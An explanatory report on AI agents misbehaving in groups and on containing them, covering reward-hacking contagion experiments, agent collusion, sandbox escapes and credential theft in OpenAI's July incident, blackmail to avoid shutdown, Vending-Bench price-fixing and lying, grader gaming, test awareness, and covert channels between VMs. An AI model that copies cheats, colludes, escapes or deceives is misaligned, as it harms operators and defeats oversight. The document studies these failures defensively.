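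A truce between agents is usually good, but some Mythos 5 agents reached one by holding a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. No user had approved the contest. The agent that wanted Rust looked for a contest that would seem neutral and that Rust would probably win. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. Agents that are good at making peace can also be good at making deals without their operators' approval, so a developer that trains agents to make peace may also get some of this deal-making.

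### How one accepted cheat spreads

In the incidents, agents that saw others misbehave often joined in, but they might have misbehaved anyway. To find out, a researcher has to control what each agent sees. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and later experiments repeated the main conditions on five other models.

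Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test cases, but allowed agents to write ABORT and explain the problem. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

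Part of the jump from 7% to 94% came from an extra sentence in the team instructions rather than from teammates' influence. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. It also explains most of the cheating that "emerged spontaneously" in a third of team agents before they had seen anyone else's work. Team agents could also see a cheat only if a teammate had managed one on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on.

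A later experiment avoids both difficulties. Vaid planted either no accepted cheat or one in otherwise similar records and compared the results:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% cheated |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect of a single example is still very large, but far from universal. In all 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Vaid warns against concluding that one company has solved the problem, because Hu and colleagues (2026), using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

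Agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance shows that the system tolerates it. They may also copy it because it shows them how to pass when they are stuck. Vaid separated these explanations by keeping the cheat the same and changing only its label. When the label said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. Some agents cited it in their reasoning, for example writing that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it anyway, because they had still learned the method.

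Catching a cheat is not enough for an operator if other agents can still read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. Nobody has yet run that test in this set-up.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

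Copying did not account for all of the cheating. The honest agents' programs kept failing the faulty test, and seeing those failures also made other agents more likely to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. An agent that sees honest work go unrewarded may start cheating without copying another agent.

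The most encouraging result in the study was that all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules when Vaid gave them a second problem. Cheating was more persistent within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). This is some evidence against the worry that bad habits will accumulate through notes in long-term memory, at least for cheating on programming tests. Notes written to persuade later instances might pass on such habits more effectively.

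Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat had no label. Agents seem to have given more weight to the system's acceptance than to the teammate's warning.

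Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads much better than how it begins. In other groups, agents have started cheating on their own. For example, Import AI reports that a swarm of agents Google DeepMind made to solve maths problems started cheating and then countering one another's cheating.

### Agents with a private line

Vaid's agents shared a record that everyone could see. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when two members of a team can also talk in secret. Its agents divide up work in simulations, such as assigning software tasks or moving patients between hospitals. They all have the same official goal of maximizing the team's total score.

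A shared goal makes collusion measurable. Let F be the team's score. Call the choices that the agents make when nobody colludes x\*, and the choices they make when some of them may be colluding x. The suspected group counts as collusive, at a chosen threshold Δ, if:

F(x\*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

Here the choices of everyone outside the group stay fixed, so the group alone is responsible for the loss. Suppose a team normally scores 100, but two agents steer patients to suit themselves, which lowers the score to 85. The loss is 15, so the agents count as collusive if the threshold Δ is 10 but not if it is 20. Incompetence can also cause a loss, which is one reason Nakamura and colleagues measure how much the group gained and have another AI model read the conversations.

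Nakamura and colleagues describe an agent's loyalty with a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent behaves as if it were maximising (1 − λ) times the team's score plus λ times the secret group's score. At 0 it is entirely loyal to the team, and at 0.3 it gives the secret group's score a weight of 30%. In some runs the researchers told agents to pursue a secret goal, which sets λ above 0 by instruction. In others they gave two agents a private channel and no such instruction. If the agents then behave as if λ were above 0, the researchers call it unprompted collusion.

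Most of the 19 models tested this way showed some tendency to collude unprompted. How alarming this is depends on what counts as collusion. In the published example of unprompted collusion, one agent uses the private channel to tell another which job it is taking, and suggests that they avoid doing the same work twice. This is close to ordinary teamwork, except that the rest of the team can't see the messages. In the prompted example, which is much more recognisable as collusion, two agents in a simulated classroom agree to dodge the heavy work, and one of them goes off to prank the teacher.

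Agents also often planned to collude and then didn't. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper", and it may happen because the agents coordinate badly or because the plan proves impossible. A monitor that reads only messages would raise a false or exaggerated alarm in such cases, and it would miss a group that colludes through its actions while its messages look innocent. The researchers gave the agents the private channel, so the results show how agents use one but not how likely they are to look for one.

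Emergence AI, which develops AI for businesses, ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that the agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. Few people will doubt that agents can do this after the wiki and the break-in at Hugging Face. Because the simulations tested what the models were capable of, they are weaker evidence that agents usually would.

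A group may also behave worse than its members would alone, even without secrecy. Shen and colleagues compared organisations of AI agents with the same underlying model acting alone, and according to Anderson's summary, the organisations often behaved less ethically. Vaid similarly found that a model that seldom cheats alone may cheat most of the time around other agents. The causes may differ, however. Dividing up a job can leave each agent with a piece that looks acceptable, which is a different problem from agents copying a bad example.

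### Ideas that a warning stopped

Bad behaviour doesn't always spread as readily as it did among Vaid's Luna agents. If it did, running large groups of agents would be close to hopeless. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from *Mind Viruses* (2026), by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to other agents, and that may change the agent's behaviour in other ways.

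The researchers started each outbreak by putting the idea into one agent's standing instructions. That agent then tried to persuade others through ordinary messages. Agents that took up the idea sometimes saved it in files, where it could remain after their working memory was cleared. In the worst case, the idea spread through the whole group and changed the group's goal.

However, the ideas did not spread to agents that the researchers had explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. A warning is one of the easiest defences to set up, since an operator can put one in every agent's instructions before work starts. Vaid's results offer limited support for this approach, because warnings also worked there when they were given before the system had accepted a cheat.

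An operator can still warn only about something it has thought of, and a general warning about infectious ideas might not stop an agent from copying a useful trick for passing a test. The July agents saw the message board as help and are unlikely to have seen it as an outbreak. Anderson's doubt about ideas that researchers choose themselves applies here too.

A warning might also do nothing against the hidden associations that Weckbecker and colleagues studied. In the outbreaks that Papadopoulos and colleagues staged, one agent argues openly for something, so the other can recognise the argument and reject it, but hidden associations contain no argument to recognise. Until someone shows that they can carry something as specific as a plan to cheat, and not only a vague preference, open persuasion and plain copying look like the more urgent problems.

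### Which settings were real?

The incidents took place on the real internet, while researchers staged almost all the other cases. The experiments differ in how much the researchers did to start the behaviour.

| Evidence | Setting | What started the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Real internet, during a hacking test | The agents, unasked |
| collusion.wiki | Real internet, during a timed lookup task | The agents, unasked |
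| Anthropic, flaw search | Real software, in an experiment | Anthropic provided a forum and asked for mutual review |
| Anthropic, turf war | Staged, after a case from real use | Anthropic set conflicting goals; the agents chose sabotage |
| Anthropic, prices | Simulated market | Anthropic asked for maximum profit; the agents chose to collude |
| Vaid | Staged programming tasks | Usually a planted cheat, against explicit rules |
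| Nakamura and colleagues | Simulated teamwork | A private channel, with a secret goal in some runs |
| *Mind Viruses* | Staged network of agents | An idea planted in one agent's instructions |

Emergence AI's simulations were also staged. Even the two incidents happened while agents were being trained or tested, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. These findings therefore don't show that a fifth of agents doing routine office work would recruit other agents into misconduct.

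The realistic cases show that agents from two developers will coordinate without anyone suggesting it. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other groups had the same opportunity and ignored it. The staged experiments do give rates, but only for conditions that a researcher chose, so it matters which experiment one compares with which incident. In the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the agents active at its height took part. Those agents could see only that their peers were attacking, and had no record that a grader had accepted an attack. Their situation was closer to the networks without labels, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, than to the condition that produced Vaid's 94%.

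## Why is it hard to fix the problem after deployment?

If agents start working together against their operator's wishes, the operator can change the software around them, change their instructions, or retrain or withdraw the model. AI companies tried all of these in 2026, and each helped to some extent. But fixing a flaw in the software leaves the agents just as inclined to look for another. Instructions protect only the runs that include them, retraining may improve a model's test results without changing much else, and withdrawing a model works only if the company controls every copy.

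### Two days of repairs in July

Heavy use by agents brought down OpenAI's package store on 4 July, and staff investigating the outage found that agents had given themselves administrator control. The staff took the store offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' logins and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. OpenAI stopped giving new research runs the shared login, blocked the part of the store that had wrongly granted administrator rights, and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software.

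The repairs seemed to hold at first. Around midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside websites through the store failed. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached a public website by another route. Later that day agents had a message board again, with messages written in folder names instead of in files as before.

The repairs were a response to a break-in, not an attempt to stop agents from communicating. OpenAI describes the clearing of the first board as a side effect of rebuilding the store. The agents' reasons for sending messages therefore remained. They still had impossible tasks and large budgets, and most of them probably still had the habit, learned in training, of looking for one another.

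A repair like this also covers only the flaws that somebody has found. OpenAI's technical report describes at least four previously unknown flaws in the store's software that agents exploited between 26 June and 13 July. The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with the first of these. Lampson warned in 1973 that nobody could be sure of finding every channel in a moderately complex system, and the July agents were searching much harder than an ordinary program would.

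Agents can keep using what they stole through a security hole after the operator closes it. On 13 July, agents stole the signing key that the store uses to check that a login is genuine. Anyone with that key can make new administrator logins, so deleting an intruder's accounts achieves little until the operator also changes the key. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key material, and code for using it, in a part of the store that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI had trained this model differently from the one behind the attack, so withdrawing the first model would not have prevented this.

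OpenAI went much further the second time. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and started to completely rebuild the affected cluster. It also cut research sandboxes off from the package store and later removed the store from that environment, which is closer to redesigning the isolation than to patching it.

### How large numbers wear down a patch

Suppose each agent has a small chance p of finding a way past a barrier, and the operator runs n agents. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

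1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a hole in the containment, the chance that at least one finds a hole is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. One success may be enough for the whole group, because the agent that finds the hole can tell the others.

Suppose a patch makes the hole ten times harder to find. Each agent's chance of finding it falls to 0.01%, and the chance that at least one agent succeeds falls to about 11%. But if the operator then runs 12,000 agents, or runs 1,200 agents ten times, the chance returns to 70%.

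To keep the risk of any of 12,000 agents getting through the barrier to 1%, the operator would need each agent's chance to be below about one in 1.2 million. That would be very hard to show, because even if no agent got through in testing, the operator would need roughly 3.6 million test runs to be 95% confident.

The formula assumes that the agents' chances are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If all 1,200 agents tried exactly the same things, they would succeed or fail together, and the group's chance would be no better than a single agent's 0.1%. Something like this happened on 9 July, when one agent gained full control of the machine running its sandbox and a second agent independently did the same that night, gaining access the group could already have had through the first.

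Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests that show how far off the formula can be. They measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. In 14 test cases, Claude operated a computer through its screen while an automated attacker tried to hijack it. Without extra safeguards, about 7% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would almost certainly succeed in all 14 cases, but the automated attacker succeeded in only seven. For the previous model, Opus 4.7, the single-attempt rate was 0.46%. The formula predicts success within 200 tries in 60% of cases, but the attacker succeeded in only one of the 14. Some cases were evidently much easier to attack than others, and repetition helped little with the hard ones.

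For copies working on the same task, then, 70% is probably too high. But the July agents had hundreds of different tasks, which led them to try different things. They also shared partial discoveries, which the formula leaves out. Agents attacking Hugging Face reused credentials and methods that others had posted, so no agent had to find the whole route alone. Nobody knows which effect was larger, and the 0.1% is only an illustration. The comparison between 1,200 and 12,000 agents is more useful than either percentage, because an operator can easily increase the number of agents tenfold without noticing that the increase has cancelled out a good patch.

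### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can also use AI to search for security flaws, and they can start before an attacker does. But AI can search thousands of programs at once, while the people who maintain a program have to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. If 100 reports arrive each week and maintainers fix 40, the backlog grows by 60 a week.

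The operator then has to install the fix, sometimes on thousands of machines, before its own agents exploit the flaw. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI noticed that the operating system on the machine running them had a recently publicized flaw. They found a published exploit, adapted it and gained full control of the machine. Publicizing a flaw helps defenders, but it also alerts any capable agent that could exploit it.

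### Instructions protect only the runs that have them

Developers can change what a model reads much more quickly than they can change the model. They usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it reads before the user's request. They also run it inside software that controls which tools it can use and how. A company can change both the prompt and the software for all its customers within a day.

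The hundredfold reduction in attacks that OpenAI reported after the incident came from changes of this kind. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the hacking test with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, instead of the lighter, more general instructions it uses to evaluate research models. This could cut the rate at which the model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task to less than 1% of what it had been.

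If a reduction of that size applied to each agent's chance in the earlier example, 1,200 agents would have about a 1.2% chance of at least one success, down from 70%. It would take 120,000 agents to bring the risk back to where it started. (The comparison is loose, because OpenAI measured how readily agents attack, which is different from how likely an attack is to work.)

"Could fall" may describe the best case, and OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates. It changed the instructions and the software together, so it's unclear which change mattered. It also used the same hacking test that had exposed the problem, so the reduction might be much smaller on a different kind of task, such as the timed web searches that led other agents to the German wiki.

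None of this protected the July runs, because OpenAI did not use its customer setup for them. The purpose of the test explains the missing filters but doesn't fully explain the lighter instructions, because an agent can show how well it breaks into a test program without being free to attack a real company. OpenAI admits that it had not extended its customer safeguards to all of its internal testing.

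Research runs often lack the safeguards of a finished product, and they include the training that shapes a model's behavior. A company that relies on a good system prompt will therefore have the least protection around its newest models, which it also understands least.

Agents can also disregard an instruction that conflicts with their goal. OpenAI had given the July agents a relevant instruction, which was to use only the assigned flaw. Anthropic found harmless examples of this when it monitored internal use of Opus 4.8. In rare cases, the model kept resending requests after an error, although its instructions said not to. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the author of the instructions had anticipated the error, but it still prioritized "the overriding GOAL stated at top".

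Even so, instructions can help with the problem that started the July incident. Anthropic gave Claude models computer tasks that it had made impossible, such as labelling an item that did not exist. The models should have reported the problem, but some created the missing item without telling anyone. Opus 4.8 overreached in this way less than earlier Claude models, and a system prompt that discouraged overreach reduced the behaviour further. An operator that expects some tasks to be broken should tell its agents what to do when they encounter one.

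### Training that improves the test score

Retraining changes the model itself, so its effects don't depend on somebody remembering to include the right instructions. But it is hard to know what it has changed.

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) found that training a model on similar dilemmas improved its scores on the test but not on separate audits that used other situations. Training of this kind had brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

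*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out that training a model on cases like those in a test makes the test less informative. Similarly, a student who memorises past exam papers can get full marks without understanding the subject, so the teacher can no longer use those papers to find out what the student knows. A developer that saw only the improved score might release the model with more confidence, even though its behaviour elsewhere was no better.

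Broader training worked better than training that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This was quite unlike the test because the people had the dilemma and the model only gave advice. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, three million tokens of this material improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

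Training also worked better when the examples included ethical reasoning. Examples of good behaviour without reasoning reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while the same examples with reasoning reduced it to 3%. A plausible explanation is that the model can apply a reason to situations the training never mentioned, but may learn only the specific action from an example without one. Kutasov and colleagues also got good results from documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, combined with stories about AI systems that behaved well.

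In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly before training it to reason. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. On more realistic tests with conversations and agents, the choice of documents made little difference.

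These early results from one model suggest that teaching through documents depends on details that nobody has worked out yet. They don't contradict the success of the ethical advice, which is a different kind of training. So although broad training can work, a developer can't assume that it has.

New failures also keep appearing in situations that earlier tests did not cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study and described four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These findings don't show that training against blackmail had failed, because the researchers were looking for other things, but they do show that a good result on last year's test is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a new situation.

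After retraining, a developer has to check whether the fix worked, and models are getting better at recognising these checks. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models to distinguish records of real use from artificial reproductions of the same tasks, Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its retraining will look more successful than it was. The checks would also have to cover groups of models, since a group can fail even when each model works properly on its own.

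### When Anthropic removed some training

One fix in 2026 did address the cause of a problem. It concerned Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. In one version, several agents compete at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in the simulation.

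Anthropic trained its next model in that line, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which was reasonable for an agent that would negotiate with strangers. But Anthropic found that the training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

Most of the bad behaviour then stopped. Andon Labs found no lying and no attempts to gain power over competitors in the new model's runs. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, so Anderson was too generous in concluding that the cartels had gone too. In one case, the model's reasoning considered whether it was colluding and concluded that the simulation allowed it. The model then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

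The change also came with costs:

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying or seeking power in the simulation | Yes | None found |
| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |
| Final balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Single prompt injections that succeeded (computer use, no extra safeguards) | 0.46% | 7.14% |

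Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic links both weaknesses to the missing training. The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole loss of income, since the income gap was much smaller at high effort than at maximum effort. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's working memory more often, so it kept losing track of the business.

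*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* suggests that the missing training also made the model easier to hijack. The evidence is mixed. Opus 4.8 was much worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting attacks when operating a computer through the screen, but better when using a web browser. The browser test probably favoured Opus 4.8 because the testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7.

Anthropic still succeeded in tracing a harmful behaviour to particular training and ending the worst of it by removing that training. But the same training had also made the model hard to exploit, and Anthropic had not yet found a way to teach that without making the model more willing to exploit others.

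The improvement did not last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the later Opus 5 took part in price coordination and invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. The model broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for a GPT model. It recognised that price-fixing might break US competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement anyway. Anthropic had said it was working on new business training, which might explain the relapse, but that is a guess.

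Andon Labs had already seen a reason to doubt how real the improvement was. When Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it seemed worried about the consequences for itself, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had more often said that the action was wrong. A model that behaves well because it expects punishment has little reason to do so when it thinks nobody will check, so two models with the same record of good behavior may act very differently in a new situation.

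OpenAI may run into a similar trade-off. In July its agents were too willing to follow one another, so it is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That is reasonable, but the closest precedent is Anthropic's training against hostile agents. Anderson adds that an agent pressured to resist other agents may become more attached to its current goal and then accept less correction from people too.

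Another part of OpenAI's plan seems less likely to backfire. The company is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and then stopping safely or asking for clarification. If an agent in July had expected credit for saying "this task is impossible", it would have had much less reason to look for help.

However, Anderson argues that a grader that punishes visible cheating also encourages the model to hide its cheating if cheating still earns a high score. In about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training runs, Anthropic found that the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic called this growing tendency the most concerning trend in the model's training, although the model's actual behaviour had improved. OpenAI's new graders will help most if the company also fixes the tasks so that honest work scores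 higher than cheating.

### Withdrawing a model

If a developer can't make a model safe, it can stop using it. OpenAI was in an unusually good position to do this because only a few of its staff used the model behind most of the July attack, and no customers depended on it.

Even stopping the test runs took several hours. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a protected store, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The response was fairly quick by human standards, but the agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI during those hours.

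On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work that used the same family of models, and it had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of other models it had built from that model. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because hardly anyone was using it.

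Developers save many versions of a model during training, and staff may copy one or build a new model from it. To withdraw a model, a company needs to know where all of these are. OpenAI needed nine days even though every known copy was on systems it controlled.

Withdrawing an AI system is also expensive. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to safety and security work, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company says these measures caused significant costs and delays. A model that customers rely on would be harder to switch off, because the customers' work would stop too. In early July, when OpenAI thought it had an ordinary security problem, it resumed testing two days after taking the store offline.

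Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer fix every copy of the model. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't recall those copies or even find them all. It can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but people who already have the old one can keep it. They also choose the model's instructions and the software around it, and they can train it further, which may remove its safety training.

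A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't take it back if the copies cause harm, and it has to decide whether to publish before it can know what thousands of copies will do in other people's hands. Anderson considers these models highly vulnerable to misuse because they depend on their own refusals to block harmful requests. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

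## What would it take to contain many agents at once?

An operator that can't rely on fixing problems afterwards has to limit in advance what agents can do together. This is difficult because agents need shared services to be useful, and every shared service can connect them. OpenAI set up its package store partly as a safety measure, so that sandboxes could get software from inside the company instead of contacting public sites. The agents then used the store both to connect with one another and to get out of their sandboxes.

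### An office of coding agents

Suppose a company has 200 agents working on one software product. They all fetch packages from one store, using a shared login that also lets them save files there. Any agent can leave a file for any other, so the store connects 19,900 pairs of agents.

The company could make the store read-only. Agents could then no longer leave notes in files, but they also couldn't publish packages that other agents needed, so a person would have to check and add each one. The store's software also has to enforce the rule everywhere. After OpenAI rebuilt its store in July, agents could still create folders without logging in, which was enough for a new message board.

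Replacing the shared login with 200 separate ones would show which agent had left each message and let the company cut off one agent without cutting off the rest. It wouldn't stop any messages. The extra work is mostly administrative, since somebody has to issue each login and cancel it when the task ends.

The company could also disconnect the store from the internet and stock it with packages that staff had checked. Agents could no longer get out through the store, but some would need packages it didn't have. If each agent does five tasks a day and 3% of tasks need a missing package, staff get 30 requests a day. At ten minutes each, the requests take five hours of staff time, and the agents have to wait for their packages.

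Another option is to divide the agents into 20 teams of ten and give each team its own store. The stores would connect only 900 pairs of agents, about 95% fewer. But the company would have to maintain 20 stores, and whatever one team discovered would stay within that team, whether a way to cheat or a way to make the product faster.

Even a private store for every agent wouldn't separate them completely, because agents building the same product have to read one another's code, and a comment in the code can hold a message. People could check every change before other agents see it, but 1,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take more than ten full-time reviewers. Most companies would probably give the job to another AI model and accept that it will miss some messages. A company can reduce the amount of review by first working out which agents need to work together.

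### What each measure takes for granted

Giving each agent its own virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) isolates the agents only if they can't affect one another through the real computer. OpenAI tested its defences by having its own models attack them. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese account of the tests, describes agents in separate virtual machines on the same hardware, with no network and no shared files they could write to. OpenAI asked them to exchange a piece of test information, and they did so through small differences in how quickly the hardware responded, a kind of channel Lampson had described in 1973.

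Most of the channels the agents used were slow and hard to exploit. In most of the tests, OpenAI had also told the agents which channel to try or given them a code to use, so the results don't show that agents would use such channels unprompted. In one test, however, they started from a broad list of flaws and built a channel themselves. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. An operator could give each high-risk agent its own physical machine, but a server that might have run 50 agents would then run one.

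Security engineers also recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The operator has to work out in advance what access that is, and can easily get it wrong. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the sandbox in the UK AI Security Institute's July test worked as its builders intended. The agents didn't have to break out of it, because they could already do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

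It is also hard to limit an agent's access precisely enough. Many operators give agents a list of approved websites, but approving a site permits everything an agent can do there. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point* describes a case at Anthropic in which a prompt injection hidden in a file led an agent to send data to the attacker's account on an approved service. The Future of Life Institute (2026) warned in a submission to the US standards agency NIST that whoever takes over an agent also takes over every account it has credentials for.

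The operator of a group of agents has to consider what their permissions allow when combined. One agent may be able to read customer records, while another can reach the internet. Each has only the permissions it needs and couldn't leak the records alone, but together they can if they're able to exchange files.

A second barrier helps if breaking the first doesn't make the second easier to get past. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took full control of the machine running its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. A separate set of network controls refused the connection. The agent then went through the package store, which had its own internet connection. As with monitors that share a weakness, two barriers are little better than one if the same service leads around both.

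If agents must communicate, the operator can give them a form to fill in instead of letting them write freely. If the form offers only four answers, such as "finished" or "stuck", each report carries two bits of information. A random 40-character password contains 240 bits if there are 64 possible characters, so an agent would need 120 reports to pass it on. At ten reports a day, this would take 12 days. But 12 agents that all had the password could pass it on in one day by each sending a different part, so the operator also needs a limit for the whole group. The timing of reports can also carry information, so the true capacity is somewhat higher. A form this restrictive also prevents an agent from describing an unexpected fault in the product, so a person has to come and look.

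Records that cover all the agents let an operator follow a password or a file from one agent to the next. They are reliable only if agents can't change them, so they have to be made outside the agents' own machines. OpenAI is also adding tripwires that rely on deception. An operator could, for example, plant a fake password that no task requires and raise an alarm when anyone tries it. If 30 agents try it on the same afternoon, they have probably been sharing it.

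Finally, an operator needs to be able to stop a whole class of agents quickly, such as every run of one test or every instance of one model. It has to know where they are all running, and the agents must not be able to interfere with the controls. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read secrets that included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. The controls for stopping agents should therefore be on a system that the agents' machines have no credentials for. A false alarm is also more disruptive when it stops a thousand agents instead of one, so staff may hesitate to use this power unless agents can save their work and resume later.

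### What OpenAI promised in August

OpenAI announced many of these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave more detail in its technical report eight days later. That report lists both finished and unfinished work under "Changes made", so the table separates them.

| | In place by late August | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines for high-risk code; two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster | Isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services |
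| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring every run in which a model has tools |
| Response | A pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert | Automatic shutdown if nobody answers the alert |
| Stopping agents | Staff who receive a severe alert can end the experiment | Tools to stop all runs of one type across the company |
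| Testing the defences | First assessments by security teams | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models |

The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern, so up to an hour could pass before staff have to pause the agents.

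Even so, the pause rule would have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03. If the rule had applied and staff had followed it, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The rule would have mattered even more on 27 June, when staff let the run continue, because they may now do that only if they can show that the alarm was false.

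These measures delay research and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in mid-August many other research runs were still waiting to move to the new environments. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 similar agents would take about as much computing power as running another 200.

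### What happened next

The plan had a real test on 20 September. According to 机器之心, an internal model was doing an ordinary training task that required finding information about a person from clues in a blog. When its search was blocked, it used a gap in the network filter to contact an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a reviewer responded about three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until people ended it.

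Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in, but stopping the agent took far longer than detecting it. OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time for 11 days.

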